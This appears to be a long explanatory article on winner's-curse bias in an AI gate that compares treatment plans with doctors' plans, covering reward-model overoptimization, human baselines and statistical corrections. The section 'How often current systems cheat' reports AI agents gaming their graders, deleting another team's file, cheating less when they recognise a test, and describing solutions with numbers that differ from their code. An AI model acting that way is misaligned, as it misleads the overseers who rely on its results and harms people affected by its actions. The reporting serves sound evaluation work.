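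A change in how the model receives the plans is another reason to repeat the audit. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, the share of problems where the highest-scoring answer was correct showed no statistically supported decline as the number of candidates grew. When it received the answer alone, that share peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because hiding the question while keeping the usual format produced no clear decline.

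### From overoptimization to current reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, popularized the idea that too much selection can backfire. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimized for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's rating rose at first and later fell.

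Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails that might explain this. They scored 16,000 short chatbot texts with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline, they suspect that errors depend on value. Optimizing for a high error may produce features that people dislike. They leave open other explanations, including the possibility that the models Gao, Schulman and Hilton used had heavier tails than the ones Kwa's team examined.

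Gui and colleagues' results make dependence look more likely. The six failures among their 65 combinations of task and model all came from MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. With Starling 7B, one of the models that failed, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 16.5 percentage points fewer correct programs than choosing at random. The drop was 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B, a far larger model. With Eurus-RM-7B, choosing between two programs helped, but the highest-scoring of 32 was correct 5.9 points less often than the highest-scoring of two.

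A model can therefore give ordinary-looking scores to chat and still favour wrong programs. The spread of the top scores, which a designer can measure without labels, predicted poorly where a cap on N would help. The tail excess predicted this very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, and the difference between the two was too small to be reliable. A designer who already has good accuracy figures for the relevant kind of task may learn little more from the audit about whether there is a problem, but the audit also shows at what N the problem begins.

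Capping N helped reliably in only nine of 130 tests on held-out halves, eight on programming and one on graduate-level science questions. It raised the share of correct winners by an average of 9.2 points in the six combinations of task and model with a negative tail excess, but by less than one point across all 65 combinations.

Other responses to the problem appeared between the two studies. According to Gui and colleagues, averaging several reward models reduces overoptimization in some settings, and newer selection rules avoid always taking the top score. One of these, Best-of-Tails, selects more or less cautiously depending on the shape of the scores' tail. Gui and colleagues could not compare their cap with it directly, but a simpler rule that softens the choice did about as well as the cap.

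The rarity of failures is reassuring for the hospital only if its candidates are produced much like those in these pools, which were ordinary samples from language models that nobody had trained against the scores. A program that has learned from its past releases which plans pass could produce many more candidates with badly inflated scores.

### A few exploits behind a strict bar

Even a small number of such candidates can make up most of what a strict gate releases. Suppose 1,000 candidates reach a gate, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are exploits that pass at any threshold. If 10% of the ordinary candidates pass, the gate releases 98 of them along with the 20 exploits, so exploits make up 17% of releases. If the designer notices bad releases and raises the threshold until only 1% of ordinary candidates pass, the gate releases about 10 of them and the same 20 exploits, so exploits make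 up 67% of releases.

In general, if a share g of the candidates are exploits and a share p of the ordinary ones pass, the exploits' share of releases is

g / (g + (1 − g) · p).

As p falls towards zero, this share approaches 100%. The ordinary candidates that pass a stricter bar may well be better, but the average release can still get worse. Suppose ordinary candidates that pass the lower bar improve on the doctor's plan by 2 points on average, those that pass the higher bar improve on it by 5, and each exploit is 10 points worse. Raising the bar, the obvious response to bad releases, would then take the average release from about as good as the doctor's plan to about 5 points worse.

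Generating more candidates has a similar effect. If each plan has an independent 2% chance of being an exploit, and exploits outscore all other plans, the top-scoring plan is an exploit for 33% of patients with 20 plans per patient and 87% with 100. Raising the threshold on the same score cannot separate exploits from good plans, so the hospital would need a second measure.

### How often current systems cheat

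Nobody has measured the share of exploits for a gate like the hospital's. The nearest figures come from tests of AI agents, which can write code, run tools and sometimes alter the tests that grade them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or rules that reaches a goal through an unintended shortcut. The label does not imply intent to deceive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated.

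In December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

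The table shows the rates for eight models and how they would affect the gate in the example if every cheat passed. The rates for the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page. The other four come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Exploits among releases if 10% of honest runs pass | Exploits among releases if 1% of honest runs pass |
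|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7% | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 30% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 47% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 70% | 96% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 94% | 99% |

The last two columns are upper estimates, because some cheats would fail and some behavior Gray Swan counts, such as crossing a boundary, does not necessarily raise a score. Still, when honest work rarely passes, even a cheating rate below 1% does not guarantee that the released work is honest.

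The rates also depend heavily on the test. On the older *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 earlier models exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one programming benchmark. A designer would do better to measure the rate on the gate's own tasks than to borrow one from a public table.

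Low rates may also partly reflect the models' ability to recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that its author, peralice, calls very tentative, describes an environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. At first, peralice took several flagged runs for mistakes by the grader because the model's description of its solution looked honest, but the numbers in that description differed from those in the code.

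Agents cheat far more often when they can see each other's work, according to Vaid (2026). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

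This undermines the assumption that exploits arise independently among a gate's candidates. If twenty agents write their candidates separately and each has a 2% chance of cheating, the pool contains 0.4 exploits on average. If they share a record of earlier submissions, most of them could copy one accepted exploit, and the gate would be choosing among versions of the same error.

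## Making the comparison with people fair

The errors described so far mostly raise the score of the system's plan. The margin also depends on the score of the doctor's plan, and a good plan can score low because the doctor wants something the score doesn't measure or knows something that isn't in the records.

### Aims that the score leaves out

Suppose the model predicts that a patient has a 78% chance of recovering within 90 days under the program's plan and a 71% chance under the doctor's. The program's plan requires six weeks in hospital, while the doctor's lets the patient stay at home. If staying at home is worth 10 percentage points of recovery to the patient, the doctor's plan is 3 points better in true value. The gate still releases the program's plan, even though both predictions are correct.

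Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted-payoff bias in a 2018 study of bail judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm that predicts misconduct may appear to beat a judge who was also trying to avoid racial disparities, or who worried more about violent crimes than minor ones. Predicting misconduct more accurately would not make that comparison fairer.

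Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show one way to make the comparison fair. They studied a large US city where bail judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also checked whether the judges who did worse on misconduct did better on racial fairness, and found that they did worse on that too.

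A hospital could similarly compare the doctor's plan only with plans that need about the same time in hospital, and record the side effects of each plan. But this covers only the aims somebody thinks to list. The law allowed the judges to consider little besides the risk of misconduct, whereas a doctor and a patient can care about almost anything.

### The allergy that never reached the records

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but five of them told the doctor they were allergic to the usual drug and nobody recorded it. The usual drug gives patients without the allergy an 80% chance of recovery and patients with it a 40% chance. An alternative gives everyone a 71% chance. The doctor prescribes the usual drug to the 95 patients without the allergy and the alternative to the other five.

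A model trained on the records of such doctors will score the usual drug at 80 and the alternative at 71, and both scores are accurate for the patients who received those drugs. For 95 patients, the doctor has already chosen the top-scoring plan, so the gate releases nothing. For the other five, it releases a recommendation for the usual drug, which scores 9 points higher than the doctor's choice. If those patients take it, their chance of recovery falls from 71% to 40%.

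Every release in this example is a mistake, because the gate releases a recommendation only when the doctor departs from the usual treatment, and this doctor does so only for a good reason. As with the early-discharge error, more records from the same doctors would not help.

Real doctors also depart from the usual treatment out of habit or haste. Correcting a needless departure gains 9 points, while overruling a justified one loses 31. The gate therefore helps on average only if needless departures outnumber justified ones by more than about 3.4 to 1. A doctor who remembers the allergy can refuse the released plan, but this doesn't protect the patient if the plan takes effect automatically or the doctor has stopped checking.

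### Testing whether people know more than the model

Comparing accuracy does not show whether doctors have information that is missing from the recorded data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes an expert who sees two relevant facts but combines them crudely, and an algorithm that sees only one of them but uses it well. The algorithm can be more accurate overall, even though the expert's predictions contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data.

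Their test looks for that information directly. If the expert's predictions add nothing to the record, then among cases with the same record they should be unrelated to the outcomes. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical records.
2. Measure how closely the expert's predictions match the outcomes.
3. Within each pair, swap the two predictions with probability one half, then measure the match again. Repeat this many times.
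4. Count how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones. If that happens in 20 of 999 repetitions, the p-value is 21/1,000, or about 2%.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked.

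Treatments are harder to test than predictions because they change the outcome. A doctor's choice of drug may be related to recovery just because one drug works better. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to actions, using a randomized trial of college advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisors met with students and chose from 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a course schedule.

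Let x be a student's record, u what the advisor learned outside it, and Δ(u) the change that an action makes to the chance of a good outcome:

Δ(u) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), x, u) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), x, u).

Here do(A = 1) means that someone imposes the action, as opposed to merely observing who received it. Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it meets three conditions:

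- The action helps this student, so Δ(u) > 0.
- The advisor is more likely to take the action because of u.
- The action helps more with u than without it, so Δ(u) > Δ(not u).

Avoiding the usual drug for an allergic patient meets all three conditions. It adds 31 points for a patient with the allergy and subtracts 9 for one without it, and the doctor avoids the drug only after hearing about the allergy.

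The trial assigned 520 students to intensive advising and 517 to ordinary advising. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisors' choices in the intensive group, which had 424 students and 3,507 meetings after data cleaning. They paired students with similar enrolment data and ran the swap test on each type of intervention. Because advisors often help students who are already in trouble, they looked for links with bad outcomes as well as good ones. Five types were significantly related to grades or re-enrolment in ways the enrolment data did not explain. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the researchers estimate that advisors may have used expertise to target about two-thirds of all interventions.

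That estimate is generous because it counts every use of the five interventions, including routine ones. The evidence for each intervention is also fairly weak, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish expert targeting, because processes with and without it can produce identical data.

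So they read the advisors' notes. One advisor had built a schedule around nearby classrooms for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Other notes suggested another explanation for one of the results. Students who ask about next term's schedule probably intend to come back anyway, so schedule advice would predict re-enrolment even if it had no effect.

A hospital could avoid part of this problem by holding the treatment fixed. Doctors would forecast recovery for patients who are all about to receive the same drug, and the hospital would test whether the forecasts add anything to the model's scores. It could also ask doctors to write down their reason whenever they depart from the usual treatment, which takes little effort and might have revealed the allergy.

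### When the low score is deserved

People often believe they have useful private information when they don't. In Angelova and colleagues' study, judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

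The other 10% beat the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the recorded information. The better judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests they were using something outside the records. The worse judges underperformed it, so whatever they added was mostly noise. They were also more likely to detain a low-risk defendant if an unrelated defendant had recently been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

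The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior doctors' departures are the ones to trust. The type of decision may be a better guide. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has practiced for a long time with feedback. Doctors usually find out about an allergic reaction quickly, but they rarely learn how a patient would have done under another plan.

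*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) reports a compatible result for managers who cap an algorithm's decisions, such as fuel prices. If the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the manager's rule does not improve, the cap usually adds nothing. It can still help if the algorithm lacks data on competitors, assumes the wrong form of demand curve or learns from corrupted data. By the same reasoning, a doctor's judgement is most valuable where more records would not correct the model's errors.

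### Choosing the human baseline

For a single patient, the right baseline is the plan their own doctor wrote, because that is the plan the AI's recommendation would replace. If that doctor is one of the best, a recommendation that beats the average doctor's plan could still be worse than the one it replaces.

A general claim that a system outperforms people needs a defined comparison group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the false impression of a standard or average human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample makes sense for measuring general abilities but would set a very low bar for treatment plans.

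*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, sets a much higher human baseline. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt makes the test harder for the AI, but selecting it also slightly inflates the human score.

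As with averaging several models' scores, adding experts helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of experiments on web pages. Their individual predictions were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. If n experts' judgements have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

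independent ones. With a correlation of 0.54, the 15 experts were worth about 1.8.

Averaging is also a problem when experts disagree about what matters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), psychiatrists rated AI responses to mental health questions. One put safety first, another gave more weight to the patient's culture, and the average of their ratings matched neither view. If one doctor values time at home and another values the highest chance of recovery, the hospital has to decide which priority applies, preferably by asking the patient.

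*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. *TasteVal* gave both the same time, computing budget and coding assistant. This suits a comparison of ability, but a gate has to compare the plans that patients would receive. Preventing the doctor from talking with the patient would equalize the conditions but make the result less useful. A large difference in time still matters, because if the doctor had four minutes and the program ran all night, giving the doctor more time might produce the same gain as using the program.

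Published results often leave out these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI systems that interpret images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for them to describe any differences between the human and AI tests, and to give a reason if the human result is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's. A hospital could use much the same list.

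### How much the baseline itself varies

One person's attempt is a noisy measure of what people can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If a system were compared with just one of those attempts, there would be an almost even chance that the person had failed.

The people who judge the work vary too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by humans that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore reported AI approval rates as a share of that 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%.

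This adjustment is sensible, but 47 changes are too few to estimate the baseline precisely. If we treat the reviews as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted figure between 42% and 62%. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers did not know who had written each change. Even after the adjustment, their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the models' score on automated tests.

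The hospital could measure this variation by having a second doctor independently write plans for a sample of patients. If two doctors' plans typically differ by 7 points, the AI's 7-point lead over one doctor is no larger than the usual difference between colleagues.

### Blind preference and real treatment

A panel that compares plans without knowing who wrote them doesn't rely on the model's score, and it avoids prejudice for or against machines. But the panel may choose differently when a patient will actually receive the plan.

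McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, tested this at a Toronto cancer centre. For each of 100 men with prostate cancer, radiation oncologists compared a plan from a machine-learning system with one made by a person, without knowing which was which. Half of the men had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. The other half were about to start treatment and received the chosen plan.

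The physicians chose the machine's plan for 83% of patients in the exercise and 61% when the choice determined treatment. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%. With 50 patients in each phase, the drop in preference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 39 points, and some of it may reflect differences between the two groups of patients. In *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network UHN's own account, medical physicist Thomas Purdie suggests that physicians may judge differently when they feel patient care is at stake. The plans were unlabelled, so open distrust of machines is an unlikely explanation.

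Oncologists still preferred the machine's plans in most of the real comparisons, and the centre later used them for most of its prostate patients. The 61% is the more relevant figure for a hospital testing a gate, although it measures what oncologists preferred, not how patients did.

A newer study was less favourable to automation. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) compared automated and conventional plans for 22 patients in Heidelberg. The reviewing oncologists had not outlined the treatment targets for the conventional plans, and they did not know which plan was automated. They chose the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for four, judged the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. If the oncologists had no real preference, a split at least as uneven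 as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time.

The two sides also had different information. The automated system used only a planning CT scan, while the staff could consult MRI scans for 10 patients and PET scans for five. The study is therefore a poor test of whether the software plans as well as people do from the same images, but a good test of replacing the clinic's current process with the software. The reviewers found 86% of the automated plans acceptable, and preparing one took about 9 minutes instead of 87. Neugebauer and colleagues recommend using the system for first drafts that a physician must review, which only have to be acceptable, not better than conventional plans.

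## Correcting the winner's score

A correction can change which plan the patient gets, or only the gain that the hospital promises the doctor. Suppose the AI's plan scores 78 and the doctor's scores 71. If a correction lowers the scores to 71.5 and 68, the promised gain halves from 7 points to 3.5, but the AI's plan is still released. If it lowers them to 67 and 68, the patient should keep the doctor's plan.

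### Shrinking equally reliable scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which pulls every score toward the average the hospital expected before it saw any scores. Statisticians call this average and the expected spread around it the prior.

Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_V², and each score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ_e². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given the score S, is proportional to

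exp[−(v − μ)² / (2σ_V²)] · exp[−(S − v)² / (2σ_e²)].

The first factor is largest at the prior mean and the second at the score. Their product is another normal curve, which peaks where

(v − μ) / σ_V² = (S − v) / σ_e².

Solving for v gives the mean of that curve, which is the corrected score:

E[V | S] = μ + λ(S − μ), with λ = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²).

This λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. It also determined the size of the inflation earlier. If plans average 65 and the true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 4 points, λ is one half. The winner's score then falls from 78 to 71.5, and the doctor's falls from 71 to 68.

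When both plans have the same μ and λ, the corrected margin is λ times the original. Its sign doesn't change, so the gate releases the same plans as before. Only the predicted gain falls, here from 7 points to 3.5. A gate that required a lead of 5 points would release this plan before the correction but not after it.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, note that once you have the scores and the prior, learning which plan won adds no information. The best of 100 plans will usually score higher than the best of 20, so shrinkage takes more points off it.

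### When the doctor's plan should have won

The order can change when the model scores some plans more reliably than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

| Plan | Score | Error variance | λ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's | 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Doctor's | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The simple gate releases the system's plan because its score of 2 is higher than the doctor's score of 1. But the doctor's plan is worth 0.25 more on average and has about a 60% chance of being better. On the hospital's scale, with a prior mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 4, the system's plan scores 73 and the doctor's 69. The correction lowers these scores to 67 and 68. Releasing the system's plan would be justified only if it scored above 77.

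If the program proposed one plan per patient and all scores had these reliabilities, the simple gate would release half the plans. One in six of the released plans would have a lower corrected score than the doctor's plan.

This pattern is likely in the hospital, because the model will usually score a doctor's standard treatment more reliably than an unusual plan from the program. The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a similar choice among 30 charities. The true effects all came from the same distribution, but half of the charities had estimates with errors four times as large. The highest estimate came from one of these noisier charities 93% of the time. When the choice was between the best-looking charity of each type, picking the one with the higher uncorrected estimate was wrong about 70% of the time. After shrinkage, with a λ of 0.8 for the reliable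 estimates and 0.2 for the noisy ones, the choice was wrong 25% of the time.

Few models output an error variance for each plan. The hospital could estimate one by retraining the model many times on resampled records and measuring how much each plan's score varies.

The verdict can also change when the two sources of plans have different averages. Suppose past cases show that the program's plans are worth 65 on average and the doctors' plans 73, and λ is one half for both. The winner's 78 then becomes 71.5, and the doctor's 71 becomes 72. A low score for a doctor whose plans are usually good is partly due to bad luck, and shrinkage corrects for this too.

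### Where the prior comes from

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates that may have the same problem. The objection fails if the prior is right, but is serious otherwise.

The reversal example is sensitive to the prior. With a prior mean of 67 instead of 65, the two corrected scores would be equal, and any higher mean would favour the system's plan. A prior standard deviation above about 6.1 points, instead of 4, would also favour it. The hospital therefore has to know the average quality of its plans to within 2 points to settle this case.

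The prior can be estimated from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. If the scores of the program's plans have a variance of 32 and errors account for 16 of it, the remaining 16 is real variation, so λ is one half. The twenty plans for a single patient are too few to measure the variance well. If the true variance is 32, the measured variance will fall outside the range from 22 to 42 about a third of the time, and those limits imply λ values of 0.27 and 0.62. Pooling scores from hundreds of patients would help. Berman and colleagues add that shrinking toward a common average underrates an option that really is far better than the rest.

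The shape of the prior also matters. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of how US neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the local area, and did worse on average where the normal curve was a poorer fit. The Bayesian estimates in *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper on product tests, also depend on the prior. They avoid overstating the impact of launched features if the prior is correctly specified.

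titotal lists further difficulties. Nobody observes the true values or the errors directly, and a correction that assumes independent errors will overcorrect when plans share them. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for such reasons. But it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding shrinkage on top would count some of the same luck twice, as titotal points out.

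For the hospital, a better source would be specialists' grades for a random sample of the program's and doctors' plans, because these grades don't depend on the model. The hospital could also try several plausible priors and release a plan only if it beats the human baseline under all of them. This would hold back some good plans but show which releases depend on a guess.

### Splitting and resampling the records

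Other corrections need no prior. In sample splitting, the hospital trains one model on half of its records and uses it to pick the winner. A second model, trained on the other half, then scores the winner and the doctor's plan.

If all 21 plans are equally good, the gate now releases one for half of the patients instead of 95%, because luck under the first model does not carry over to the second. However, the gate still tends to release plans that the second model overrates. If halving the records doubles the variance of that model's errors, the released plans still lead by an average of 6.4 points, compared with 7.9 without splitting. Splitting prevents many useless releases but does little to correct the predicted gain from the plans that are still released. To correct that gain, the hospital would have to score those plans on a third set of records or shrink their leads.

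Splitting also makes the choice worse, because the first model has less data to learn from. Andrews and colleagues estimated how much worse in simulations based on JOBSTART, a US trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Using half the data to choose the best site lowered the average earnings effect at the chosen site by $514, or about 26%.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. For a single patient, though, the halves may pick different plans, and the average describes neither, so cross-fitting is better suited to judging a whole system. Portugaly and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, developed a related method for policies learned from randomized trials. They train many models on random resamples of the data and decide each case using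 only the models that did not train on it. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, but the method requires a trial that assigned treatments at random with known probabilities.

The bootstrap keeps all the data for the choice and estimates the inflation by repeating the selection:

1. Draw a new set of records of the same size from the original set, at random and with replacement.
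2. Retrain the model and see which plan wins.
3. Take that plan's new score and subtract its original score.
4. Repeat this 200 times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the winner's original score.

This correction leaves the same plan on top of the program's list but can change whether the gate releases it. If the average difference is 7.5 points, the winner's 78 becomes 70.5, just below the doctor's 71. The doctor's score is not adjusted because nobody chose that plan for its score.

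The bootstrap works poorly when the best plans are nearly tied, which is when the hospital needs it most. It treats the original scores as the true values, and because those scores are more spread out than the true values, it underestimates the inflation. Smaller resamples can fix this, but Berman and colleagues found that resamples that are too small overcorrect, and theory gives little guidance on the right size. The bootstrap also takes a lot of computation, because the hospital must retrain its model 200 times for one estimate. To get an interval around that estimate, the hospital must repeat the whole procedure within each of many resamples.

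### Intervals that allow for the selection

A hospital may want a range for the winner's true value as well as a single corrected number. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, contains the true value less than 95% of the time when the score belongs to a winner.

Andrews and colleagues correct this by conditioning on which option won. Plan 14 could win only by outscoring the runner-up, so given that it won, its score follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value that would put the observed score at the median of this truncated curve, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The 95% interval runs from the true value that would put the observed score at the 97.5th percentile to the one that would put it at the 2.5th.

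The simplest alternative is the projection interval, which is wide enough for all twenty plans' intervals to contain their true values at once 95% of the time. It must then contain the winner's. The hybrid method, which Andrews and colleagues recommend by default, applies the conditional correction but restricts the true value to a slightly wider projection interval. The table applies each method to a winner that scores 78, if the twenty scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 4:

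| Method | Estimate and 95% interval if the runner-up scores 77 | If the runner-up scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78 (70 to 86) | 78 (70 to 86) |
| Projection | 78 (66 to 90) | 78 (66 to 90) |
| Conditional | 68 (19 to 84) | 78 (69 to 86) |
| Hybrid | 68 (63 to 84) | 78 (68 to 86) |

A winner 8 points ahead needs almost no correction and still beats the doctor's 71, but a winner only 1 point ahead loses 10 points and falls below the doctor's plan. The conditional interval is then almost useless, because a score just above the cutoff is about what we would expect from any poor plan that happened to win. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) states the conditional test more simply: at the 5% level, the winner's p-value must be less than 5% of the next-smallest one, so near-ties cannot pass.

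In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimates showed that growing up in the selected areas was associated with an adult income 12.3 percentile points higher than growing up in the areas where families with housing vouchers typically lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.3 points and the conditional estimate was 8.2. The intervals averaged 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional method. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the selected areas still look clearly better, so in this case the correction lowered the estimated gain without changing the decision.

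The conditional interval has a 95% guarantee whichever option wins, while the hybrid has it only on average over winners. Both assume normal errors with known variances and correlations. In simulations where the errors were only approximately normal, *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that conditional methods gave much narrower intervals, which contained the true value too rarely.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, drop the assumption about correlations. Their method, the zoom correction, needs only a limit on how often each score's error exceeds a given size. This is useful for a gate, since a hospital that wants an interval for the lead over the doctor's plan will find that all twenty leads share the error in the doctor's score. For the lower end of the interval, a simplified version of the method works as follows:

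1. Compute how far the interval must extend below the winner's score to allow for all the candidates.
2. If the lowest-scoring candidate trails the winner by more than four times that distance, drop it, at a small cost in the permitted error rate.
3. Recompute the distance for the remaining candidates, and repeat until the lowest of them is close enough to stay.

When there is a clear winner, the result approaches the usual interval. But the hospital would gain little from this, because with twenty plans and an error of 4 points, the starting distance is about 12 points, and a plan must trail the winner by more than 48 points before it has no effect on the result.

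The zoom correction helps more when many candidates are plainly worse than the best, as on a public ranking of AI models. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. At 90% confidence, the standard method left nine models that could have the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction left six. Zrnic and Fithian expect the hybrid method to give the narrowest intervals in most cases when the correlations are known and the errors are close to normal.

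### Which correction does best

No correction wins on every measure. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments in which 20 to 100 people received one of two treatments, with 20,000 runs for each setting. They describe the gap between treatments by Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. They also simulated tests with two to ten options, using data from the testing platform Optimizely, where 82% of the options had no effect. The table shows which method did best:

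| Gap between options | Least bias in the winner's estimated value | 95% intervals closest to their promise | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| Small to medium (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Cross-fitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | No correction |
| Large (d = 0.8) | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Testing platform (d = 0.04 to 0.08) | Cross-fitting | Empirical likelihood | No correction |

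Berman and colleagues' own method, empirical likelihood, first tests whether the top options are tied and then sets the width of the interval accordingly. Their guarantee holds for any fixed gap between those options as the data grow, but not uniformly over gaps that are almost zero.

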